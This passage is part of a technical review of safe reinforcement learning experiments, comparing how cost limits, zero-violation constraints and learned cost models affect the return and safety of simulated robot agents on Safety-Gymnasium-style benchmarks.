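| Walker2d | 20 to 5 | 19.5 to 4.9 | 3,075 to 3,057 | 0.6% |
| Humanoid | 20 to 5 | 19.7 to 5.0 | 6,248 to 5,876 | 6.0% |
| Push | 35 to 20 | 36.2 to 19.8 | 4.77 to 1.81 | 62% |
| Button | 40 to 20 | 38.3 to 18.5 | 8.96 to 2.62 | 71% |

The margins are 15 units in four cases and 20 in the fifth. The margins on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid are the widest relative to the original limit, at 75 per cent of it, yet return fell least on these three tasks.

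All three involve running. The robot earns reward for moving forward, less a penalty for very large actions, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a speed threshold. It can run just below the threshold for the whole episode and collect nearly all the return possible within the cost limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps, lowering the limit from 20 to 5 means the robot can speed in 15 fewer steps. Even if it ran at twice the threshold speed in those steps, it would cover only about 1.5 per cent more distance.

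The measured losses on HalfCheetah and Humanoid are larger than that. A robot's speed varies from step to step, so an agent that must exceed the threshold less often probably has to lower its average speed slightly. Chance may also contribute. Across five training runs at the limit of 5, returns varied by ±124 on HalfCheetah and ±210 on Humanoid, where the losses were 184 and 372. On Walker2d, returns varied by ±142 and the loss was 18, so the true loss could easily be zero.

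On Push and Button, the robot has to move among obstacles to earn any reward. Moving a box to its target or reaching the next button exposes it to more contacts, so under a tighter limit it has to take detours, slow down or reach fewer targets. The drops in reward, 2.96 on Push and 6.34 on Button, were more than four times the spread across runs at the looser limit, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

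Li and colleagues call the result a collapse in performance and argue that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible. These tasks were still feasible in the strict sense, because the trained agents had average costs of 19.8 and 18.5 under a limit of 20. The limit also wasn't the only cause of the collapse. On Push, the obstacles don't move, so a robot that starts clear of them and stands still has a return and a cost of zero. Running the agent trained at a limit of 35 in 55 per cent of episodes and standing still in the rest would give an average cost of 19.8, the same as the agent trained at 20, but a return of 2.61 instead of 1.81.

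Reducing the average cost to 19.8 on Push therefore need not have lowered return by more than 45 per cent, and the rest of the 62 per cent loss reflects a failure of training. The same calculation for Button gives a loss of 52 per cent instead of 71, although a moving gremlin might occasionally hit a stationary robot there. Losing half the return is still a very large loss. Each task was tested at only two limits, so the results don't show where between them most of the loss occurred. A margin of 5 might have lowered the return on Push by very little or by a great deal.

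The performance losses also depend on hazard zones having no physical effect, which lets the robot save time by driving through them. If contact damaged the robot or ended the episode, driving through a zone would earn less reward, and a safety margin would reduce performance by less.

Even on a running task, a margin may substantially reduce return if it applies to the speed threshold itself. CRAX's Velocity task keeps the cost limit at 25 but lowers the threshold for the humanoid robot from 1.41 metres per second to 1.06 and then 0.71. Lowering the threshold by a quarter reduced PPO-Lagrangian's return by 35 per cent, from 2,443 to 1,594, and halving it reduced return by 65 per cent, to 844.

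PPO-Lagrangian probably lost much of its return because it failed to learn how to earn reward while moving slowly, rather than because of the lower speed itself. CRPO, another algorithm in the same benchmark, alternates between steps that improve return and steps that reduce cost, and does not use a multiplier. Its returns at the three speeds were 2,824, 2,953 and 2,846. Its costs, between 29 and 36, exceeded the limit of 25, but the excess seems far too small to explain a return more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's at the lowest speed.

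### A fixed penalty instead of a limit

Designers who use a fixed penalty can make an agent more cautious by increasing the weight on cost. PPOCost, a method from an earlier video-game benchmark called HASARD, uses this kind of penalty.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 for every task, and the resulting costs on the easiest levels ranged from 1.0 for the humanoid on Velocity to 150.8 on Push. If the limit is 25, the humanoid's cost is 24 below it and the cost on Push is six times the limit. A weight that keeps the cost under this limit on one level of a task may also fail to do so on a harder level. On Goal, the cost was 10.2 on the easiest level, 50.2 on the next and 87.5 on the hardest.

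Where the penalty does leave a margin, the difference in return gives a rough estimate of the performance lost. On the easiest level of Goal, PPOCost earned a return of 27.1 at a cost of 10.2, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at 24.9. The more cautious agent's return was therefore 21 per cent lower, and its cost was nearly 15 units lower. On Circle, where the robot earns reward for orbiting a point without leaving a bounded area, PPOCost earned 103.8 at a cost of 11.9, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 89.9 at 25.3. Allowing a higher cost cannot reduce the best achievable return, so PPO-Lagrangian missed return that was available well within its limit. Comparing the two agents therefore cannot show how much performance is lost to caution on that task.

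### Changing the limit after training

Some agents learn offline, using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. Two methods for such agents treat the cost limit as an input that the operator can change after training. Researchers can therefore test many limits on one trained agent with little extra computation, and avoid the variation that comes from training a new agent for each limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action in a recorded episode. Its inputs include the total reward and total cost over the rest of the episode. In use, the operator sets a target for each, and the software subtracts each step's reward and cost from these targets. The operator can therefore tighten the limit by entering a lower target cost.

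The experiments tested the method on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle within boundaries. When the target return was fixed, the actual cost rose with the target cost but stayed below it. The actual cost levelled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the recorded data. With a cost limit of 10, the agents' costs were between 45 and 88 per cent of the limit on all five tasks.

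The operator may also ask for a return that is impossible within the chosen cost limit. The method handles this by adding training examples that pair impossible targets with the best recorded episode within the limit, so the agent learns to give priority to the limit. On these tasks, adding the examples lowered average cost from 154 to 72 per cent of the limit and reduced average return by only about 2 per cent.

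Recorded episodes can also provide an estimate of the price without any training. Liu and colleagues define a frontier for a set of recordings, which gives the highest return of any episode whose cost is at most κ:

PF(κ) = max R(τ) over recorded episodes τ with C(τ) ≤ κ

Here R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and cost of episode τ. Comparing PF(25) with PF(20) gives a quick estimate of the reward lost to a margin of 5. If the best episode below the limit earned more than any episode above it, the limit probably makes no difference. The estimate assumes that a policy can reproduce the recorded episodes. In a highly random task, the best episode at a given cost may just have had a lucky start, in which case the frontier overstates the return an agent would get on average.

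*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, called CAPS, which trains one policy to maximise return and another to minimise cost. At each step, both policies propose an action. For each action, CAPS adds the cost incurred so far to an estimate of the future cost, assuming that the cost-minimising policy takes over after the next step. It rejects any action for which this total exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining action with the higher estimated return. If it rejects both, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

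The experiments compared two versions of CAPS, built on different offline algorithms, with the Constrained Decision Transformer on 38 tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost stayed within the limit. The higher limit in each row applies to the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and the lower one to the rest.

| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | Constrained Decision Transformer |
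|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Halving the cost limits from 10 and 20 to 5 and 10 reduced the number of tasks on which the IQL version complied from 28 to 18. An operator who enters a stricter limit may therefore not get the full margin. If the real limits are 10 and 20 and the operator enters 5 and 10 as a precaution, the IQL agent exceeds the stricter limits on 20 tasks. On some of these, the margin may still have kept the agent within the real limit, but the counts don't separate those cases from real violations. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended higher limits.

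The counts don't measure lost return either. In a separate comparison averaged over three cost limits, the IQL version of CAPS had a normalised return of 0.36 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and its cost was 72 per cent of the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer had a return of 0.54, but its cost was 166 per cent of the limit, so part of its advantage came from exceeding the limit. On a set of simulated driving tasks, both methods stayed within the limit on average, and CAPS had a slightly higher return (0.36 compared with 0.35) at a lower cost.

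A theorem in the CAPS paper gives one way to choose a margin. It assumes that the cost estimates are exact and that some policy can meet the entered limit. The expected cost of a T-step episode under CAPS is then at most the entered limit plus Tε, where ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between any two states that could follow the same action. Entering a limit of d − Tε would therefore guarantee an expected cost of at most d, provided some policy can meet the stricter limit. But in an episode of 1,000 steps with d = 20, an ε of 0.02 would reduce the entered limit to zero. The guarantee is useful mainly for systems whose next state is nearly certain.

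### Random seeds and tuning

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents with very different returns. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task and measured how precisely smaller groups of seeds estimate the average. With the results for return and cost combined, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about plus or minus 90 per cent of the average with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. The experiments on both offline methods used three seeds, and Li and colleagues used five.

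With ten seeds, the figure was about 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but still about 30 per cent on Push, Lift and Pathway. Ten seeds might therefore be enough to detect a 10 per cent loss in performance on Goal, but probably not on Push. Using only a few seeds can also make results look more precise than they are. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

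More seeds don't correct for poor tuning, which affects every run. With the default settings and a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 25.3 on Push at a cost of 24.6. Tomilin and colleagues then changed the setting that restricts how far the policy can change in a single update, and the return rose to 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. Removing a bonus for varied behaviour reduced the return to 4.7 at a cost of 24.6. The return varied by a factor of 17 while the cost barely changed. On Goal, the same series of adjustments produced returns that ranged only from 31.6 to 37.2.

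An algorithm's tuning can bias the measured performance loss in either direction. If the default settings suit a loose cost limit better than a strict one, the comparison will overstate the loss from the margin. If they work badly at both limits, the comparison may understate it, because the agent's return is already too low to fall much further. A fairer comparison would tune the algorithm separately for each limit, which multiplies the number of training runs.

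A comparison of final agents also leaves out the violations that occur while they learn. On the easiest level of Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained algorithms exceeded the limit during training but ended with costs below 25. One of them, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 units on average over all of training. P3O also learned faster than the Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. If the agent learns on a real machine, a margin might prevent many of these early violations, but an experiment that records only the final cost would not measure this benefit.

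## Agents trained with a cost limit of zero

Cost cannot be negative, so a limit of zero gives the widest safety margin that an agent could meet. Average cost is zero only if the cost of every episode is zero, so the agent must avoid every unsafe step in every episode. In experiments, agents trained this way often do little of their task, and on the harder tasks they still exceed the limit.

### Ten algorithms on seven tasks

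In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained ten existing algorithms with a cost limit of zero and compared them with a new algorithm, also called SB-TRPO. They used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Goal and Push at level 2 for the Point and Car robots, Circle for the Car, and speed-limit tasks for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Swimmer, a snake-like one. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, for 20 million steps per seed. The table shows six of the results for the Point robot on Goal.

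| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

None of these agents met the limit. C-TRPO, the safest, had a violation in about one episode in eight, and the average cost of FOCOPS was more than three times the customary limit of 25. CPO completed 93 per cent of episodes without a violation on Push with the Car robot, the highest share on any of the four Goal and Push tasks, but its return there was −1.4.

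The robot loses reward for moving away from the goal, so its return can be negative. As on Push, a robot that starts clear of the hazards and never moves has a return and a cost of zero. CPO and C-TRPO had negative returns and positive costs, both worse than staying still, so the cost limit cannot be the reason for their results.

Their violations were also long. CPO's average cost of 9.3 came from 14 per cent of episodes, so those episodes averaged about 66 each. The same calculation gives about 56 for SB-TRPO, which had violations more than twice as often. The violations may be long because a robot that has learned to move very little stays in a hazard once it has drifted into one.

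Some of the remaining cost may come from exploration. The figures cover the last 50 episodes of training, when the agents were still adding random variation to their actions.

On the speed-limit tasks, a limit of zero was much easier to meet. On Hopper, CPO had a return of 880 and a cost of 0.0. C-TRPO's cost was also practically zero, but its return was 4.2. CPO's return was about 200 times higher under the same limit, so C-TRPO's overly cautious policy was a failure of training. In videos of the Car robot on Circle, agents trained with CPO and C-TRPO behaved similarly, driving back and forth near the centre, where they rarely crossed the boundary and earned little for circling.

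### A penalty that cannot fall

In their simplest form, Lagrangian methods update λ after each batch of episodes by this rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the batch and η is a small step size. Suppose η is 0.01, λ starts at zero, and five batches have average costs of 50, 30, 10, 0 and 0. With a limit of 25, λ moves to 0.25, 0.30, 0.15, 0 and 0. The penalty disappears once the agent is safe, so the agent is free to seek more reward. With a limit of zero, λ moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Because C − d is never negative, λ never falls, and every early accident raises the penalty for the rest of training.

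Wagner and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend heavily on the starting value of λ, which can be too low or too high, just as a fixed penalty can. PPO-Lagrangian's results also varied greatly between seeds. On Hopper, an average of 58 per cent of its episodes were free of violations, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so some seeds must have produced agents that were almost always safe and others must have produced agents that were almost never safe.

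The problem does not depend on the update rule. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ jumps from zero to the highest permitted value as soon as the average cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of zero, any violation causes this jump.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, once the penalty λ is high enough, a perfect learner would choose the highest-reward policy with zero cost, and raising λ further would not make it more cautious. But real agents work from noisy estimates, and λ multiplies the noise in the cost estimate too. When λ is very high, this noise can swamp the differences in reward that the agent needs to learn its task.

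Designers also cannot work out in advance how high λ needs to go. The theory of sample sizes gives an upper bound on λ, and *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives a similar one. Both bounds divide by how far the cost can fall below the limit. When the limit is zero, the cost cannot fall below it, so the bounds are infinite.

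Raising the penalty multiplier λ doesn't guarantee safety either. If the agent estimates the same cost for a safe action and an unsafe one, no value of λ will make it prefer the safe one. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step problem in which λ grows without limit for this reason while the policy stays unsafe.

### Updates that ignore reward

CPO becomes conservative in a different way. Each update must keep the policy within a trust region, a set of policies that behave much like the current one. If any policies in this region meet the cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest return. Otherwise it makes a recovery update, which reduces cost as far as possible and ignores reward. With a limit of 25, recovery ends when the average cost is back below 25, but with a limit of zero it continues until violations stop altogether, which may never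 happen on a hard task.

Wagner and colleagues show the consequence with a two-decision problem. In the first state, the agent chooses whether to enter a second state, and it can earn reward only by entering. In the second state, one action is safe and the other incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action, so it earns the reward without incurring a cost.

Let p be the probability that the agent enters and q the probability that it then takes the unsafe action. The expected cost is proportional to pq. Suppose both start at 0.5. The agent can reduce the cost by entering less often or by acting more safely once inside. Entering more often would increase the cost as long as q is above zero, and q never reaches exactly zero, because the trust region excludes any policy that completely drops an action the current policy takes. CPO therefore never raises p, and its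 return can't exceed half of the best possible, however many updates it makes. If p had started at 0.1, the return couldn't exceed a tenth of the best possible.

The new algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase return. The main experiments set β to 0.75. For example, if p is 0.5 and q has fallen to 0.01, raising p to 0.6 while lowering q to 0.007 still reduces pq from 0.005 to 0.0042. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version, for problems with finitely many states and actions, approaches the lowest attainable cost and the best return available at that cost. The version they trained relies on approximations and has only a local guarantee.

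They also measured the angle between each update and the direction that would increase return fastest. At more than 90 degrees, a small update reduces return. On Circle with the Car robot, the angles for CPO and C-TRPO were mostly about 90 degrees or more, which suggests that both algorithms spent much of training in recovery. The angles for SB-TRPO were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

SB-TRPO was less conservative, but it was also less safe than CPO on Goal. When Wagner and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9, they found a nearly linear trade-off between reward and the share of violation-free episodes. The same β doesn't always give the same level of safety. With β still at 0.75, changing only the method of estimating how good each action is reduced the share of violation-free episodes on Goal with the Point robot from 68 to 51 per cent.

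*AutoCost* (2023) also tested CPO with cost limits below zero. No policy can meet such a limit, so CPO optimizes only for the constraint throughout training. It came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but its performance dropped significantly. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

### Raising the limit from 0 to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the existing algorithms with a limit of 15. They conclude that on the easier tasks the agents became much less safe with little gain in reward, and that on the harder tasks reward rose modestly but safety clearly declined.

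The reward measure in this comparison counts every episode with a violation as zero, so it falls automatically when violations become more common. On Swimmer, CPO's share of violation-free episodes dropped from 99 to 0.1 per cent, so its measured reward was bound to be close to zero however well the robot swam. Dividing the measured reward by the share of violation-free episodes gives the approximate average return in those episodes.

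| Task and algorithm | Violation-free episodes, limit 0 | Limit 15 | Return in those episodes, limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, CPO | 99% | 54% | 1.0 | 15.4 |
| Car Circle, C-TRPO | 97% | 69% | 0.6 | 15.9 |
| Car Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 44% | 13.6 | 15.5 |
| Point Goal, CPO | 86% | 69% | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Point Goal, C-TRPO | 88% | 66% | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Point Goal, RCPO | 85% | 71% | 0.0 | 1.4 |

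The higher cost limit corrected the excessive caution of CPO and C-TRPO on Circle. Their reward rose from almost nothing to about that of TRPO-Lagrangian, so the conclusion that reward barely improved on the easier tasks is wrong for these two. However, they then violated the constraint in a third to a half of episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian had already learned to circle with a limit of zero, so it had much less to gain. The gains on Goal were smaller and may be overstated, because violation-free episodes probably include more of the easy layouts.

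C-TRPO with a cost limit of 15 also came close to SB-TRPO on Goal with the Point robot. When episodes with a violation are counted as zero, C-TRPO scored 1.2 and was violation-free in 66 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.6 and 68 per cent for SB-TRPO. On this task, an older algorithm with a looser limit achieved much of SB-TRPO's advantage over the more conservative algorithms.

Wagner and colleagues report that agents need to incur some cost before they can learn a task. The amount was about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Push with the Point robot and well below 1 on the circling and speed-limit tasks. They argue against positive limits because designers would have to tune the limit to each task and algorithm. The figures also suggest that a margin can cause timid behaviour well before the limit reaches zero.

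### When researchers abandoned the zero limit

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) began with a limit of zero on several tasks and found that the agents learned nothing. In one task, a simulated hand with 24 joints has to turn a pen to a given orientation. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of a drop. As they lowered CPO's limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, it learned not to move. They settled on 0.1, which permits a drop in one episode in ten, and used the same limit for simulated robots that had to run without falling.

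They attribute the timidity to early failures. An agent fails often at the start of training, learns from the penalties that most situations are dangerous, and stops exploring before it can learn otherwise. They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island without stepping into water. The first agent, trained with a penalty for failure instead of a cost limit, ended up moving between two or three squares near the start. It assigned the same low value to every square, whether or not the square was near water. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water as an input, learned to reach the goal. The island and the penalty were the same for both, so the first agent's timidity came from its failure to learn which squares were dangerous.

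Their remedy is to train a separate network to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and to give this prediction to the agent. With the limit at 0.1, adding this prediction raised CPO's average return on the pen task from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. The original agent had therefore missed return that was available without extra drops. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the hand could learn to turn the pen without ever dropping it.

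In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) kept the limit at zero and changed the agent's actions instead. In Safety Gym's Push tasks, their agent chooses a nearby point for the robot to reach. A planner computes a smooth path to that point around the obstacles, and a third component steers the robot along it. Because the planner handles safety, the agent can learn from reward alone. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot delivered the box, with the average cost in brackets.

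| Task | With the planner | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 84% (0.00) | 77% (5.04) | 8% (1.39) |
| Car, level 1 | 88% (0.00) | 83% (14.44) | 11% (3.64) |
| Point, level 2 | 57% (0.00) | 40% (27.40) | 2% (4.73) |
| Car, level 2 | 58% (0.25) | 38% (41.58) | 0% (7.28) |

CPO produced a reckless agent here, but an overly cautious one in Wagner and colleagues' experiments on level-2 Push, where returns were negative and costs averaged about 4 to 6. The two groups used different code, training lengths and versions of the task. Even so, a zero limit evidently doesn't determine whether an algorithm will produce a reckless agent or an overly cautious one.

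The planner's results show that these tasks offer a good deal of reward at almost no cost, but not that the existing algorithms could have found it with the information they had. The planner starts with information about which objects are dangerous, treats them as stationary and uses a separately trained steering component. It is also slow, averaging 0.083 seconds per step compared with 0.00017 for CPO. When Yang and colleagues replaced the planner with a policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian to reach nearby points safely, the average cost on level-1 Push with the Point robot rose from zero to 24.

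The planner keeps a safety margin beyond the distance the rule requires, to allow for errors in perception and steering. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the perception errors by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. Return rose from 4.31 to 10.00, with no increase in cost, for a robot that can move freely in any direction, but hardly changed for the Point robot (5.69 compared with 5.70).

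They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push a box around marked hazards. The method delivered the box in 8 of 10 layouts, while TRPO-Lagrangian delivered it in none. Both had a cost of zero, so they would have scored the same on a test that recorded only safety.

### Telling an infeasible task from a training failure

All seven tasks in Wagner and colleagues' experiments appear to be feasible at a limit of zero. A robot can meet the limit on Goal, Push and Circle by staying still, if it starts in a safe place, and on the speed-limit tasks by moving slowly. The agents' violations therefore come from the training methods and the noise in their actions. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that, with a limit of zero in Safety Gym environments, CPO and two Lagrangian methods still had a small but persistent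 cost, while an algorithm that applies the constraint to individual states reached zero.

A limit of zero is more likely to be truly infeasible when hazards can move into the agent, as the gremlins can on the Button task. Yang and colleagues also note that a robot may already be in a state from which no safe path exists. To check whether the limit is feasible, researchers could train an agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. Reaching zero cost would show that it is, but failing to reach zero would be inconclusive, because this training can fail too. On a task small enough to list every state and action, a linear programme gives the lowest possible cost exactly.

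A feasible task may still offer very little reward at zero cost. In the three-route example, the only policy that met the strictest limit earned nothing. Detecting this requires a good estimate of J*(0), the best return available without any violation. A planner, or an agent given extra information such as the true positions of the obstacles, can provide a lower bound if it incurs zero cost. If its return is well above the trained agent's, something other than the limit is holding the trained agent back. This comparison works only if the extra information doesn't permit anything that the trained agent's sensors would make impossible. Otherwise, a loss caused by poor perception will look like a failure of training.

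Researchers could then start the ordinary algorithm from a competent safe policy, such as one that imitates the planner. If the return stays high, the earlier failure was probably due to exploration, because the algorithm could keep a good policy but not find one. If the return falls back towards zero, the update rule itself makes the policy too cautious. In the two-state problem, CPO starting with p at 0.99 and q at 0.01 would probably not lower p much, so its return would stay close to the best possible.

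Finally, a safety claim needs enough test episodes, run without exploratory variation. Yang and colleagues tested each trained policy this way for 50 episodes, or 200 per task across four seeds. Even if none of the 200 contains a violation, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 violation-free episodes.

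No amount of testing can establish a rate of exactly zero. Theory offers little help either, because guarantees about violations during learning usually require a policy that stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), for example, assumes a positive limit and a known policy that stays strictly below it. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without such a policy, no algorithm can ensure zero violation in every problem.

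## Experiments with learned or uncertain cost estimates

In the experiments described so far, the agent received the true cost of each step from the simulator. Many real agents will have to estimate it, and the value of a safety margin then depends on how wrong the estimates are. Suppose an agent sets its budget 5 units below the real limit and uses all of it, according to its own estimates. If those estimates are 7 units too low in total, the agent exceeds the real limit by 2. If they are accurate, the margin only reduces its return. Several research groups have therefore tried to add caution mainly where the estimates are poor.

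### How underestimates arise

One cause is the way agents choose actions. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but an agent that looks for the lower one will find an 8 in three cases out of four, so the cost it expects averages 9. With ten such actions it finds an 8 almost every time. In general, if Q is the true future cost of each action and ε is random error that averages zero:

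E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

Gao and colleagues detected this bias in CPO and a Lagrangian method by comparing their cost estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes.

A different error arises when designers cannot write down a cost function and ask people to compare episodes instead. An annotator says which of two episodes was safer and labels each one safe or unsafe. A cost model then learns to give every episode a number, Ĉ, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two numbers into a probability:

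P(A is safer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)))

A difference of 1 between the two numbers gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a difference of 5 gives 99 per cent. Moving them further apart than that hardly improves the fit, even if B was a hundred times as dangerous as A. The model can therefore rank every episode correctly and still understate how bad the worst ones are.

This matters because the limit applies to average cost. Li and colleagues point out that one accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs and the distribution has a heavy tail. For example, nine episodes with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 150 have an average of 24, which is above a limit of 20. A cost model might give the nine episodes −0.2 each and the tenth 1.5. These scores rank and classify all ten correctly, but their average is −0.03, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

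### Four agents on the Goal task

Li and colleagues tested how such errors affect an agent's behaviour. On the Goal task, with a limit of 20, they compared an agent trained on the true cost with three agents that learned the cost from labels. One used the standard Bradley–Terry model. Another used RLSF, an earlier method that classifies each step as safe or unsafe and adds up the unsafe ones. The third used their own method, which adds a "dead zone" to the Bradley–Terry model. They averaged each result over five random seeds.

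| Cost used in training | Return | True cost | Learned cost | Accuracy of cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 | – | – |
| Standard model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 0.12 (limit 0) | 85% |
| Dead-zone model | 23.41 | 18.50 | 0.50 (limit 0) | 87% |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | 89.52 (limit 20) | 83% |

With the standard cost model, the agent's estimated cost was almost exactly at the limit, but its true cost was 35 per cent above it. On this task, correcting the underestimate with a dead zone reduced the true cost by 31 per cent and the return by only 3.5 per cent, which was less than the spread in return between seeds.

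With RLSF, the error went the other way. Its learned cost was more than four times the limit, although its true cost was less than half the limit. The penalty would therefore have kept rising for an agent that was already safe, much as it does with a limit of zero. The low true cost doesn't fully explain the low return. Running the dead-zone agent in 44 per cent of episodes and standing still in the rest would also give a cost of about 8.2, but with a return of 10.4 instead of RLSF's 5.78.

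The three cost models classified episodes with similar accuracy, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed which agent would exceed the cost limit and which would be too cautious. On Button, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model (82 compared with 80 per cent), but its agent's true cost was 50.78, above the limit of 40, while the dead-zone agent's was 37.51.

The size of the underestimate also depended on the task. Li and colleagues set the limit to 20, and the agent trained with the standard model exceeded it on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 2.5 units on the three running tasks and by 5.7 to 8.2 on the three with obstacles. A margin wide enough for the obstacle tasks would therefore have been much wider than necessary for the running tasks, although a wide margin on average cost had reduced return very little on the running tasks.

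No margin would have corrected every error. On Push, with a limit of 35, the agent trained with the standard model had a higher true cost than the one trained on the true cost (41.85 compared with 36.17), yet a lower return (4.09 compared with 4.77). The dead-zone agent reduced the cost to 34.86, but its return was 3.20, a third below that of the agent trained on the true cost. If a cost model penalises the wrong behaviour, an agent can lose return even when its average cost is about right.

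### How the dead zone works

The dead zone changes how the cost model learns from episodes that annotators have labelled unsafe. The standard loss for such an episode is −log σ(Ĉ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It falls as the learned cost rises above zero. The new loss is:

−log σ(Ĉ − w)

Here w is the width of the dead zone. When w is 1, an unsafe episode needs a learned cost 1 higher than it would without a dead zone to achieve the same loss. For an unsafe episode with a learned cost of zero, the upward push on the estimate grows from 0.5 to 0.73. The loss for safe episodes does not change.

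In the ten-episode example, raising the bad episode from 1.5 to 2.5 would move the average from −0.03 to 0.07. The policy would then correctly appear to exceed the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe episodes higher learned costs. They argue that this recovers the heavy tail of the true distribution, but the theorem does not establish this. Adding 1 to the learned cost of every unsafe episode would also satisfy the theorem, without making the worst episodes stand out from the merely bad ones.

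The cost model first learns from 18,000 labels on recorded episodes, with w fixed at 1. While the agent trains, the model receives another 2,000 labels on new episodes, and the algorithm adjusts w by comparing the share of episodes with a learned cost above zero with the share that annotators label unsafe. If the first share is 30 per cent and the second is 40 per cent, the model is underestimating risk and w should increase. If the first is larger, w should decrease.

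Adding the second stage reduced the agent's true cost on Goal from 22.70 to 18.50. However, the comparison uses only the number of unsafe episodes, while the constraint depends on how unsafe they are. In the ten-episode example, the model identifies the one unsafe episode with or without the dead zone, so both shares are 10 per cent and the algorithm would leave w unchanged, even if w were zero.

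The starting width therefore still matters, as a further experiment found.

| Starting width | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Push: return | Push: cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 | 28.05 | 4.15 | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 | 27.46 | 3.81 | 40.26 |
| 1 | 23.41 | 18.50 | 3.20 | 34.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 | 16.49 | 2.96 | 30.91 |

A width of 0.1 had almost no benefit on Goal, and the later adjustment did not compensate for this. Increasing the width from 0 to 1 brought both tasks within their limits and lowered return by 5 per cent on Goal and 23 per cent on Push. Increasing it from 1 to 2 reduced cost further, although both agents were already within their limits. On Goal, this second increase lowered return by 0.45 per unit of cost removed, compared with 0.12 for the first, although the drop in return was within the spread between seeds.

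Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary safety margin, training the standard model's agent with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. They report that its true cost fell, but that the trade-off with return was worse than with the dead zone. They add that designers often couldn't use such a margin, because the real limit is implicit in the annotators' labels and nobody knows it as a number. This is a fair objection, but the dead zone also needs a suitable width. Li and colleagues judged a width of 1 to be best partly because it brought the learned costs closest to the true ones, a comparison designers can't make if they don't have the true costs.

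The method also adds a term to the loss that rewards the cost model for spreading out its estimates, so that the agent gets a clearer signal about which behaviour to avoid. Removing this term lowered the return on Goal from 23.4 to 20.7 and left the cost at about 18.4. The dead zone may account for most of the improvement in safety, but keeping the drop in return on Goal small required both changes.

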